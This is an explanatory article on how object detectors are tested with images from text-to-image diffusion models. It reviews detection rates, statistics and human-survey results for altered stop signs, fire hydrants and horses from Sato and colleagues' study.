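# Testing object detectors with images from text-to-image diffusion models

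## Object detectors, image generators and two kinds of error

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "horse" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance cameras rely on object detectors. Most standard detectors are trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and researchers compare them on other photographs from the same dataset. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 object categories, but the 2014 release leaves out 11 of them, so a detector trained only on COCO can assign only 80 classes.

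A text-to-image diffusion model (a generator, for short) turns random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. Since the early 2020s, generators have made pictures that pass for photographs, and researchers have begun to run detectors on them. The detectors sometimes miss a stop sign that any driver would notice, or report one where people see none.

Image generators can supply test images that are hard to find as photographs. A tester who wants pictures of a fire hydrant in deep snow may find few photographs, but can generate hundreds of images. However, people drew the bounding boxes in COCO by hand, while a generated image comes with only its prompt, which may not describe what the image shows. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from this lack of reliable labels.

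### From pixels to boxes

A detector first runs the image through a neural network called the backbone, which turns the pixels into a coarser grid of numerical features. The three best-known families of detector differ in how they predict boxes from these features.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. The first stage slides a small network over the feature grid and places nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position (three sizes in three shapes). For each anchor, the network predicts how to shift and stretch it to fit an object, along with an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds any object. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gets roughly 20,000 anchors. Many of the boxes land on the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its close neighbours, leaving about 2,000 region proposals. The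 second stage takes the top-ranked proposals, typically 300, and gives each a class and a tighter box. The detector can miss an object at the first stage if no proposal covers it, or at the second if the classifier labels the proposal as background.

YOLO, short for "you only look once", has no separate proposal stage. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Each box's confidence stands for the probability that it holds an object, multiplied by how well the box should fit. Multiplying again by the class probability gives the final score, so a low score can mean doubt about the object or its outline. The name now covers a long line of models, so results labelled only "YOLO" are hard to interpret without a version number. *Ultralytics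 YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two output branches. The default branch returns at most 300 boxes with no suppression step, while the other needs suppression but is usually slightly more accurate.

DETR uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, which *MDETR* (2021) compares to slots. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) used 100 of them. Each query draws on the features of the whole image and on the other queries, then outputs either a class with a box or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query and teaches the remaining queries to output "no object", so the model learns to avoid duplicates and needs no suppression. On COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, DETR performed as well as a Faster R-CNN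 of the same size. It did better on large objects and worse on small ones, which matters for tests with generated images because a prompt like "stop sign" tends to produce one large sign.

To judge whether a predicted box is right, testers compare it with a box that a person drew. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

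$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels coincide and one is then shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels gives an IoU of 0.33. Under the common rule, a box counts as correct when its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

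The confidence threshold determines which boxes count as reports. Detectors produce many weak candidates, and the user discards those that score below the threshold. Raising it removes false alarms but also loses more real objects. There is no standard value. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) sets it at 0.9, while Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) ran YOLO models at 0.01 in *RF-DETR*. A detector that fails at 0.9 may have drawn a perfect box with a score of 0.6, so a failure rate is nearly meaningless without its threshold. Some objects are missed at any practical threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that some detectors missed pedestrians in the foreground even at 0.01.

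### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, give the standard account. In training, the program takes a real image $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, until only noise is left at the last step (often the thousandth). A neural network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and goes through the steps in reverse, predicting the noise and removing part of it each time. Faster methods skip most of the steps. Latent diffusion models, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion, also reduce computation by running the process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder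 expands into pixels at the end.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language model that turns the words into vectors. The noise predictor takes these vectors as an extra input at every step. How strongly they pull depends on the guidance scale, $w$. In the usual method, classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

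$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At $w=1$ this is the prediction with the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion often set $w$ to around 7.5. Higher values tend to produce pictures that follow the prompt more closely and look more alike, and very high values produce garish colours. No value guarantees that the object in the prompt appears in the picture.

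The random seed fixes the starting noise. With the same seed, prompt, settings and software, the generator makes the same picture, and changing only the seed gives a different picture. Fifty test images of a stop sign are therefore often made from one prompt with fifty seeds. A detector's results on them apply to that prompt, generator and guidance scale, and may change if any of the three changes.

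### Natural adversarial images

Ordinary photographs can also fool vision models, and Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected thousands that do in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They worked with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label and draw no boxes (similar photograph sets for detectors came later). They downloaded pictures for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They discarded a picture if either of two versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Then they limited how often the same misclassification could recur and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the classifier filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeats, and 80 after the manual selection.

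The finished set, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, labelled about 2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A companion set, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the classifier's classes, but that the classifier assigns to one of those classes with high confidence.

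ImageNet-A is good evidence that such photographs exist and that different models share the weakness. But it is not a representative sample of the photographs people take, so the 2% does not measure a classifier's accuracy on photographs in general. Only 11% of the dragonfly downloads passed the classifier filter, and some of those may have shown no dragonfly, since the labels came from website users.

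The idea also applies to generated images. A natural adversarial image here means a realistic image that a model gets wrong and people get right, with no pixel-level noise added to fool the model.

Most research on fooling vision models instead changes the pixels of an existing picture. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write the altered image as $x'=x+\delta$. An optimiser searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that causes an error while keeping the distance between $x'$ and $x$ under a limit $\epsilon$ (here a size, not the noise above). The two pictures can look the same to a person. Lin and colleagues point out that these perturbations often stop working when somebody prints the picture and photographs it. An optimised patch is more likely to keep working when photographed. It confines the change to a small area,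 such as a square on a shirt, and alters the pixels there as much as necessary, usually producing a pattern that people notice.

When a photograph is perturbed, the right answer for the clean original still applies to the copy. An image generated from scratch has no original, so somebody has to look at it and say what it shows.

### Three ways of making test images

The simplest way uses the prompt only. The tester writes a prompt, makes pictures with several seeds, and runs the detector afterwards. The detector has no influence on the pictures, so the share of errors is a fair estimate of how often that prompt leads to that error with that generator. (It stops being fair if the tester tries fifty prompts and publishes the worst.)

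In a search guided by the detector's scores, the tester runs the detector on each picture and uses the resulting boxes and confidences to choose the next prompt or seed. This needs only the detector's output, so it also works on a commercial system whose internals are secret. Nguyen and colleagues class such attacks as black-box. Because the search steers towards failures, the share of failures among its final pictures depends on how long it ran, and readers also need the number of attempts to interpret that share.

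The third way uses the detector's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower a score, so it requires full access to the detector. Lin and colleagues made patches this way. They generated a patch from a prompt, added noise up to step 500 of 1,000, and removed it in three denoising iterations. They then pasted the patch onto people in photographs, adjusted it to lower the detector's highest "person" score, and repeated the cycle. The patches look like ordinary pictures because the diffusion model keeps pulling them back towards the prompt. For whole images, *VENOM* (2025) counts three earlier diffusion methods that start from random noise, all aimed at classifiers. *NatADiff* (2025) calls its own gradient-based method computationally expensive and does not expect this to change much.

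*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers, makes a similar distinction between attacks that exploit gradients and attacks that use the generator only to render images. The distinction matters because attacks that use gradients can add faint patterns that fool one detector but that people can't see. An image with such patterns is more like a perturbed photograph than an ordinary photograph that the detector happens to get wrong. Running a second detector that was not used to make the image is an obvious way to check for this.

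### Missed objects and false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues separate attacks that make objects vanish from attacks that fabricate them. The same split applies to errors that nobody planned. A missed object is one that people see and the detector does not report; a false alarm is one that the detector reports and people do not see. For a picture and a class, say "stop sign", there are four possible outcomes:

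| | Detector reports a stop sign | Detector reports no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| **People see a stop sign** | Correct detection | Missed object |
| **People see no stop sign** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Many studies report only the detection rate, which is the share of images in which the detector reports at least one object of the prompted class above a set confidence. This rate adds up the left-hand column, so it combines images in which people see the object with images in which they don't. Suppose the detector reports a sign in 80 of 100 images. If people see a sign in all 100, the detector missed 20, and a higher rate would mean fewer misses. If people see a sign in none, all 80 detections are false alarms, and a higher rate would mean more of them. If people see a sign in 50, the detector could have made anywhere from no misses and 30 false alarms to 20 misses and 50 false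 alarms.

The best-known study, on stop signs generated from prompts, falls mostly in the bottom row. According to *MAGIC* (2024), the study alters prompts to remove the sign's usual shape, colour, text or pattern, and the attacker wants the detector to still report a stop sign.

Which row a picture belongs to depends on label validity, meaning whether the image really contains the object named in its prompt. Suppose a generator leaves the sign out of 10 pictures in 100 for the plain prompt "stop sign". A perfect detector then has a detection rate of 90%, and a careless reader will count the other ten pictures as misses. Altered prompts raise the opposite problem. If the prompt asks for a blue stop sign and people agree that the result is a stop sign, a detector that reports a stop sign is correct, whatever the attacker intended. Only people can judge whether the object is present, and the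 work is slow. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise the class list and spend several months selecting images.

A detector may draw a good box around a stop sign but label it "frisbee". This single mistake counts as both a missed sign and a false alarm for a frisbee. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) also lists wrong-class errors as a possible cause of a miss. The detection rate also does not depend on where the box is, so a detector that overlooks the sign in the foreground but reports a stop sign on a distant wall gets full credit for the image.

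### Average precision and small samples

Researchers usually measure detectors on photographs by average precision (AP), which combines both kinds of error. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes the calculation. The evaluator ranks all predictions in the dataset by confidence, then goes down the list and calculates the precision and recall so far after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The COCO version averages this area over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and over all classes. On its 100-point scale, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5, and Robinson and colleagues report 60.1 for the largest RF-DETR, a descendant of DETR.

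AP can hide false alarms because it needs no confidence threshold. For example, suppose a detector makes three predictions for two real objects, and one prediction is false. If the false prediction has the lowest confidence, it ranks below both correct ones and AP is still 100. If it has the highest, AP drops to 67 under COCO's rules. Carion and colleagues even raised DETR's AP by 2 points by replacing each "no object" output with the next most likely class. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model with the best AP found 1,465 apples and missed 46 at a threshold of 0.05, but it also produced 920 false positives. Its recall was 97% and its precision 61%, which the study reports with 95% Wilson intervals.

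A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For a proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ images it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

If a detector reports a stop sign in 45 of 50 pictures, the rate is 90% and the interval runs from 79% to 96%. If it does so in 10 of 10, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give a range of exactly 100% to 100% in the second case, which is absurdly precise for ten pictures. Studies of generated images often have only a few dozen per prompt, so a difference of ten percentage points between two detectors may be due only to chance variation between seeds. The interval accounts for this variation, but not for a badly chosen prompt or for pictures that do not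 show what the prompt names.

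## Detection rates on prompted stop signs, fire hydrants and horses

The best-known test of detectors on generated images uses deliberately incorrect stop signs. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) tested how often detectors still reported a stop sign when generators were asked for blue ones, square ones and ones with "hello" on them. In its headline result, detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of the images with altered text, while 93% of people saw no stop sign.

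Sato and colleagues presented such pictures as a security problem at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2024, because somebody could print one and trick a driverless car into braking. Besides these false alarms, they report results for plain prompts, which give some information about missed objects, but they hardly discuss those results.

### Prompts, pictures and detectors

Sato and colleagues drew on earlier research on human vision suggesting that people recognise objects mainly by shape, texture and colour. They split texture into text and pattern, because people may not accept a sign as a stop sign without the word "STOP". This gave them four features to alter, each with its own prompt template.

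| Feature altered | How the prompt changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | Object name only | stop sign |
| Shape | A shape before the name | square stop sign |
| Colour | A colour before the name | blue stop sign |
| Text | Other words on the object | stop sign with "hello" on it |
| Pattern | A painted pattern | stop sign with a checkerboard pattern paint on it |

The templates can be combined to alter any of a stop sign's four features (shape, colour, text and pattern), which gives 16 prompts, including one with no alterations. The prompt with all four alterations is for a blue square stop sign with "hello" and checkerboard paint on it. For fire hydrants and horses, the published results cover only shape, colour and pattern.

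Every altered prompt still contains the name of the object, which conflicts with the alteration. For example, "stop sign" implies a red octagon with the word "STOP", while "blue square" specifies a different color and shape. The prompt therefore does not guarantee that the features Sato and colleagues describe as "removed" will be missing from the image. They acknowledge that a generator might still draw an ordinary stop sign.

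Three generators each produced 50 images per prompt: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. The five detectors tested on these images were DETR, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5, the older YOLOv3, and RTMDet, a fast detector from 2022. All five were trained on COCO and used a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The full dataset is much larger. It has 45,820 pictures of 15 classes and adds four more generators (DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Midjourney and Google Duet). There are at least 50 pictures per prompt where the generator has a programming interface, and at least 20 where somebody had to make them by hand. But the detailed rates cover only the three main classes and three main generators, and only the plain prompt, the single alterations and the prompt that alters everything. That comes to 2,400 pictures, about 5% of the dataset. (The study behind *MAGIC* later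 ran YOLOv5 on the released stop signs for all 15 altered prompts.)

The next table gives the average detection rate of the five detectors, in percent. The stop sign rates come from the paper, and the others from the supplement by Sato and colleagues.

| Class | Generator | Plain | Shape | Colour | Text | Pattern | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | DALL-E 2 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 82 | 51 | 6 |
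| Stop sign | Stable Diffusion 2 | 74 | 37 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 28 |
| Stop sign | DeepFloyd IF | 98 | 66 | 88 | 88 | 82 | 32 |
| Fire hydrant | DALL-E 2 | 86 | 14 | 86 | – | 65 | 4 |
| Fire hydrant | Stable Diffusion 2 | 82 | 12 | 94 | – | 94 | 3 |
| Fire hydrant | DeepFloyd IF | 96 | 52 | 88 | – | 88 | 47 |
| Horse | DALL-E 2 | 74 | 86 | 34 | – | 13 | 9 |
| Horse | Stable Diffusion 2 | 84 | 98 | 59 | – | 50 | 53 |
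| Horse | DeepFloyd IF | 88 | 90 | 68 | – | 52 | 26 |

If the generator followed the prompt, a high rate suggests that the detector missed few objects in the "plain" column and raised many false alarms in the "all" column. The columns in between are harder to interpret. For example, the 94% for Stable Diffusion 2's recoloured hydrants may include no false alarms.

### Missed objects on plain prompts

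The averages hide large differences between detectors. These are the detection rates on the plain prompts alone, again in percent:

| Class | Generator | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN | RTMDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | DALL-E 2 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop sign | Stable Diffusion 2 | 74 | 50 | 84 | 86 | 76 |
| Stop sign | DeepFloyd IF | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
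| Fire hydrant | DALL-E 2 | 96 | 34 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Fire hydrant | Stable Diffusion 2 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Fire hydrant | DeepFloyd IF | 98 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Horse | DALL-E 2 | 76 | 48 | 78 | 84 | 86 |
| Horse | Stable Diffusion 2 | 86 | 60 | 90 | 88 | 94 |
| Horse | DeepFloyd IF | 96 | 54 | 98 | 94 | 100 |

YOLOv5 reports a hydrant in 17 of DALL-E 2's 50 pictures of plain fire hydrants (34%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 48%). DETR reports one in all of the same 50 pictures (100%, with an interval of 93% to 100%). DETR therefore reports a hydrant in 33 pictures where YOLOv5 does not, and the reverse never occurs. If the two were equally likely to be the one that reports a hydrant when they disagree, the chance of a split this lopsided would be less than one in a billion.

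Nobody labelled these 50 pictures, so the detectors' disagreement alone does not show which one is right. But RTMDet also reports a hydrant in all 50, Faster R-CNN in 49 and YOLOv3 in 48. The simplest explanation is that the hydrants are there and YOLOv5 missed about 33 of them.

The other possibility is that all four detectors report a hydrant that isn't there. They were trained on the same photographs, so they could share a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had been trained on different photographs. Still, they don't report a hydrant in every image DALL-E 2 generates. When the prompt alters shape, colour and pattern together, their detection rates on DALL-E 2's images drop to between 0% and 16%.

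It is less clear why YOLOv5 misses them. It finds 96% of Stable Diffusion 2's hydrants and 84% of DeepFloyd IF's, so the cause seems to be how DALL-E 2 draws hydrants or the scenes it puts them in. Some of the 33 may also be near misses, in which YOLOv5 drew a good box but gave it a score of, say, 0.4. Sato and colleagues took YOLOv5 from its developers and the other four detectors from the MMDetection toolbox, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. They also don't say which size of YOLOv5 they used, although the sizes differ in accuracy.

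YOLOv5 has the lowest rate in eight of the nine rows. For DeepFloyd IF's horses, it detects a horse in 27 of the 50 images while RTMDet detects one in all 50, which suggests that YOLOv5 missed 23.

That reasoning does not work when no detector comes close to 100%. For Stable Diffusion 2's plain stop signs, the best rate is Faster R-CNN's 86%. The other seven pictures may show a sign that Faster R-CNN missed, or no recognisable sign. In at least 18 pictures, Faster R-CNN reports a sign and YOLOv5 does not, but somebody would have to look at them to confirm that YOLOv5 missed a sign. DALL-E 2's horses have the same problem, with a best rate of 86%.

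The remaining exception, RTMDet's 20% on Stable Diffusion 2's plain hydrants, is probably a mistake in the table. The other four detectors detect between 94% and 100% of the same hydrants, and RTMDet detects 100% of the hydrants that Stable Diffusion 2 made in another colour, which ought to be harder. The next row, for altered shape, also has 20% for RTMDet, so somebody may have copied the number into the wrong cell. Without it, the average for plain hydrants from Stable Diffusion 2 would be 98% instead of 82%. The 20% is weak evidence of a failure by RTMDet unless running the detector again on the released pictures confirms it.

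A small Korean study had already found that a detector missed objects in generated pictures. In *A Case Study of Object detection via Generated image*, Kang, Hong and colleagues (2022) wrote 61 prompts for DALL-E 2 about animals doing unlikely things, such as a cow opening a refrigerator and taking out a sandwich. They checked the labels by hand, at least informally, by keeping only pictures that looked like photographs and roughly matched the prompt. They then ran YOLOv5x, the most accurate of the YOLOv5 models they considered, on the remaining 185 pictures, which contained 192 animals of eight kinds.

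Of the 192 animals, YOLOv5x drew a box around 166 (86%) but classified only 116 (60%) correctly. Accuracy was by far the lowest for bears, at 6 of 38 (16%, interval 7% to 30%). YOLOv5x often labelled them as teddy bears, people or dogs. Without the bears, it classified 71% of the animals correctly.

Kang and colleagues also state that YOLOv5x drew boxes around only 58.93% of the bears, but no whole number of bears out of 38 gives that percentage. Their overall total implies that it boxed 33 of the 38 (87%), in which case it found most of the bears but misclassified them.

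The researchers conclude that the detector does worse on generated pictures than on ordinary ones, but they did not test it on photographs for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of the generator from that of the strange scenes. A bear sitting on a chair and eating a sandwich would be odd in a photograph too, and the detector might also call it a person there. The study is still a useful precedent because it counts errors on animals that people could see in the pictures.

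### False alarms on altered prompts

With every feature altered, the detectors report far fewer objects, but some of them still report many:

| Class | Generator | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN | RTMDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | DALL-E 2 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Stop sign | Stable Diffusion 2 | 30 | 6 | 48 | 30 | 24 |
| Stop sign | DeepFloyd IF | 60 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
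| Fire hydrant | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Fire hydrant | Stable Diffusion 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fire hydrant | DeepFloyd IF | 72 | 8 | 7 | 66 | 84 |
| Horse | DALL-E 2 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 18 |
| Horse | Stable Diffusion 2 | 68 | 12 | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Horse | DeepFloyd IF | 44 | 2 | 28 | 14 | 44 |

DETR's 7% on DeepFloyd IF's hydrants cannot be right either, because with 50 pictures the rate must be a multiple of 2%. My guess is that a zero is missing and the rate should be 70%, which would be close to the rates of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and would raise the row's average from 47% to 60%. The published average uses the 7%.

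When all features are gone, detectors still report an average of 6% of the stop signs generated by DALL-E 2, 28% of those by Stable Diffusion 2 and 32% of those by DeepFloyd IF. Sato and colleagues give 32% in their introduction as the rate for generated stop signs, but that is the figure for DeepFloyd IF alone. The average over the three generators is 22%.

They also write that the detectors' averages are all at least 37%, and that this share of the pictures could serve as attacks. But these averages include the plain prompts, on which a detector that reports a stop sign is correct. (One of them, YOLOv5's average on DALL-E 2's pictures, is in fact 34%.)

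The ranking of the three generators by average detection rate changes with the object, and only DALL-E 2 has a low average for all of the objects. Stable Diffusion 2 has the lowest average for hydrants (3%, against 4% for DALL-E 2 and 47% for DeepFloyd IF) but the highest for horses (53%, against 9% and 26%).

The detectors also rank the image generators differently. YOLOv3 detects twice as many stop signs in images from DeepFloyd IF as in those from Stable Diffusion 2, while DETR detects more in those from Stable Diffusion 2. The gap between the averages of 28% and 32% is therefore very weak evidence of a difference between the generators. All five detectors ran on the same 50 images, so averaging their results is not equivalent to testing 250 images.

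Some of these differences may come from how closely each generator followed the prompt. If Stable Diffusion 2 tended to ignore the alterations and draw an ordinary horse, a detection rate of 53% would suggest that the detectors were working correctly. If DALL-E 2 followed its prompts closely and drew things that no longer looked like stop signs, that would explain its 6% rate. The detection rates alone are not enough to tell whether this happened, and Sato and colleagues did not show people any altered pictures from either generator.

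The effect of a single alteration depends on the class. For hydrants, only shape matters much. The average detection rate drops to 14% for DALL-E 2 and 12% for Stable Diffusion 2 when the prompt changes the shape, but stays at 86% or more for all three generators when it changes the colour. For horses, it is colour and pattern that lower the rates.

Altering the shape of a horse raises the detection rate for all three generators. YOLOv5 detects 60% of Stable Diffusion 2's horses with the plain prompt and 92% with the altered shape, and the intervals (46% to 72% and 81% to 97%) do not overlap. Sato and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the extra word led the generator to draw the whole animal more clearly. The higher rate makes it hard to think of the alteration as removing what makes a horse a horse.

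Sato and colleagues describe YOLOv5 as slightly more robust than the other detectors because it reports fewer of the altered objects. It reports none in five of the nine rows above and averages 3% over all nine, while the others average between 22% and 34%. But it also reports fewer objects on the plain prompts, averaging 66% against 86% to 94% for the others. Part of its apparent robustness therefore comes from a general tendency to report fewer objects, which also makes it miss real ones.

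Caution does not fully explain YOLOv5's results, however. On DeepFloyd IF's stop signs, YOLOv5 detects 88% of the plain ones and none of those with every feature altered, while YOLOv3 detects 100% and 60%. YOLOv5's rate of correct detections is therefore 12 percentage points lower, but its rate of likely false alarms is 60 points lower. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all of them find the same share of plain objects, and then count the false alarms. Sato and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and did not publish results at other thresholds.

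Sato and colleagues also ran four image classifiers on the same pictures and got higher rates. With all features altered, the classifiers labelled 51% of DALL-E 2's pictures as stop signs, 47% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 78% of DeepFloyd IF's. These rates are not comparable with the detectors'. The classifiers were trained on objects cropped from COCO photographs and have to choose one of the COCO classes for every picture, whereas a detector can report no object at all. A classifier may label a blue square with writing on it a stop sign only because the other classes fit even worse.

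### What people saw

To find out whether the altered pictures still look like stop signs, Sato and colleagues recruited 82 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. For each picture, participants answered yes or no to whether it showed the object. The pictures were real photographs and images from DeepFloyd IF and BigSleep, an older generator that does not use diffusion. There were three images for each prompt from each generator, and three photographs for each class.

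BigSleep's pictures were so poor that at most 4% of the answers were yes, even for plain prompts. The table compares, in percent, DeepFloyd IF's results with the earlier average detection rates.

| Class | Who answers | Photograph | Plain | Shape | Colour | Text | Pattern | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | People | 65 | 56 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 25 | 8 |
| Stop sign | Detectors | – | 98 | 66 | 88 | 88 | 82 | 32 |
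| Fire hydrant | People | 88 | 57 | 1 | 31 | – | 48 | 2 |
| Fire hydrant | Detectors | – | 96 | 52 | 88 | – | 88 | 47 |
| Horse | People | 82 | 59 | 7 | 14 | – | 2 | 7 |
| Horse | Detectors | – | 88 | 90 | 68 | – | 52 | 26 |

The headline result comes from the column for altered text. Detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of those pictures, while 7% of people's answers were yes. There are three reasons to doubt that 88% of the pictures fool a detector but almost no people.

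The 88% is an average over 50 pictures, while the 93% comes from only three of them. The answers of 82 people are strong evidence about those three pictures but very weak evidence about the other 47. Yes answers averaged 7% across the three, so no single picture can have had more than 21%, and most people must have rejected all three.

Even if most people rejected each of three pictures chosen at random from the 50, the Wilson interval for the share that most people would accept as stop signs would still run from 0% to 56%. At the upper end, the share of false alarms could be as low as 32%.

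The three pictures were not drawn at random either, because Sato and colleagues chose them from pictures that had already fooled at least one detector. For altered text, this filter removed at most two of the 50 pictures, since Faster R-CNN alone reported a stop sign in 48. It could have removed up to 20 when all features changed, because the best detector reported a stop sign in only 30. A bigger unknown is how the researchers picked three pictures from those that passed, since a preference for striking examples would lower people's detection rate.

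The most serious problem is that it is unclear what a "no" means. Only 65% of people's answers for photographs of real stop signs were yes. If a "no" meant that there was no stop sign, a detector that correctly reported every real sign would be counted as raising a false alarm about a third of the time. On DeepFloyd IF's plain stop signs, which nobody had tried to alter, people said yes 56% of the time, while the detectors reported 98% of the signs.

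The participants may have been answering a different question from the one Sato and colleagues describe, which is whether the object is in the picture. The survey form is titled "AI Images' Realism Survey". *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, quotes the survey's core question as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" Somebody who sees an obviously generated stop sign could honestly answer no.

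The results for horses suggest the same thing. Only 2% of answers were yes for horses with an altered pattern, and 14% for those with an altered colour. Most people can recognise a painted horse, so many of those who said no probably meant that it was not a real horse. The same applies to horses with an altered shape, which detectors reported 90% of the time, while people said yes 7% of the time. This gap is slightly wider than the headline one and just as hard to interpret.

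Ma and colleagues asked 121 people the same question and got a more sensible baseline, with 90% saying yes to ordinary stop signs. So the word "real" does not by itself explain the earlier figure of 65%. The form's title may have made people suspicious, or the three photographs may have been unusual.

They also tested new pictures made with the method of Sato and colleagues, sorted by whether the word "STOP" was visible. People said yes to 68% of the pictures with the word and 26% of those without, which supports the claim that people rely heavily on the text. The test also showed that altered prompts can still produce signs that say "STOP". Sorting by prompt alone would put these signs in the altered group.

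Part of the original finding still holds. The photographs and plain pictures give a baseline for how suspicious people were, and the drop from 56% on plain stop signs to 7% on those with altered text is too large for suspicion alone to explain. The three text-altered pictures in the survey looked wrong to most people, and at least one detector reported a stop sign in each. False alarms of this kind therefore do occur, but nobody has measured how common they are. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, they did not confirm how people see every picture.

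The 150 images of stop signs with altered text across the three main generators would be a good set to label first. A few people could do it in an afternoon, recording whether each image shows a stop sign and whether it looks like a photograph. Their labels would turn the detection rates into counts of missed objects and false alarms.

### Other classes and newer models

Sato and colleagues chose stop signs, fire hydrants and horses because detectors had reported them more often than other classes in early trials on generated pictures. Some of the rates above are therefore likely to be higher than those for a typical COCO class, and they are not a reliable guide to the rates for cars or dogs.

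Results for the full set of 15 classes appear only in summary charts. Besides stop signs, fire hydrants and horses, the classes are car, dog, hot dog, traffic light, zebra, frog, bird, boat, airplane, bicycle, cat and carrot. Each box in the charts summarizes 90 detection rates, one for each class with each of the six detectors.

Sato and colleagues point out that the median stays above zero for all three generators even when every feature is altered, and conclude that there is always some vulnerability. This threshold is easy to meet, because a median above zero means only that at least half of the pairs had a rate above zero, and a single detection in 50 pictures is enough for that. The list also includes frogs, which is odd. COCO's ten animal classes are bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe, so a detector trained only on COCO cannot report a frog.

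The sixth detector was YOLOv8, from 2023. It generally reported stop signs more often than YOLOv5, especially in DALL-E 2's pictures, and Sato and colleagues call it more vulnerable for that reason. They give the comparison only as a bar chart. More reports may well mean more false alarms on altered prompts, but they would be an improvement on the plain prompt. YOLOv5 reported only 76% of DALL-E 2's plain stop signs, while the other four detectors reported all of them.

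All of these generators and detectors are now old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment with newer ones. Ma and colleagues come closest by including YOLO11, a detector from 2024, but they made their pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a minor update of one of the original generators. They also shrank the pictures and pasted them into photographs, which makes detection harder.

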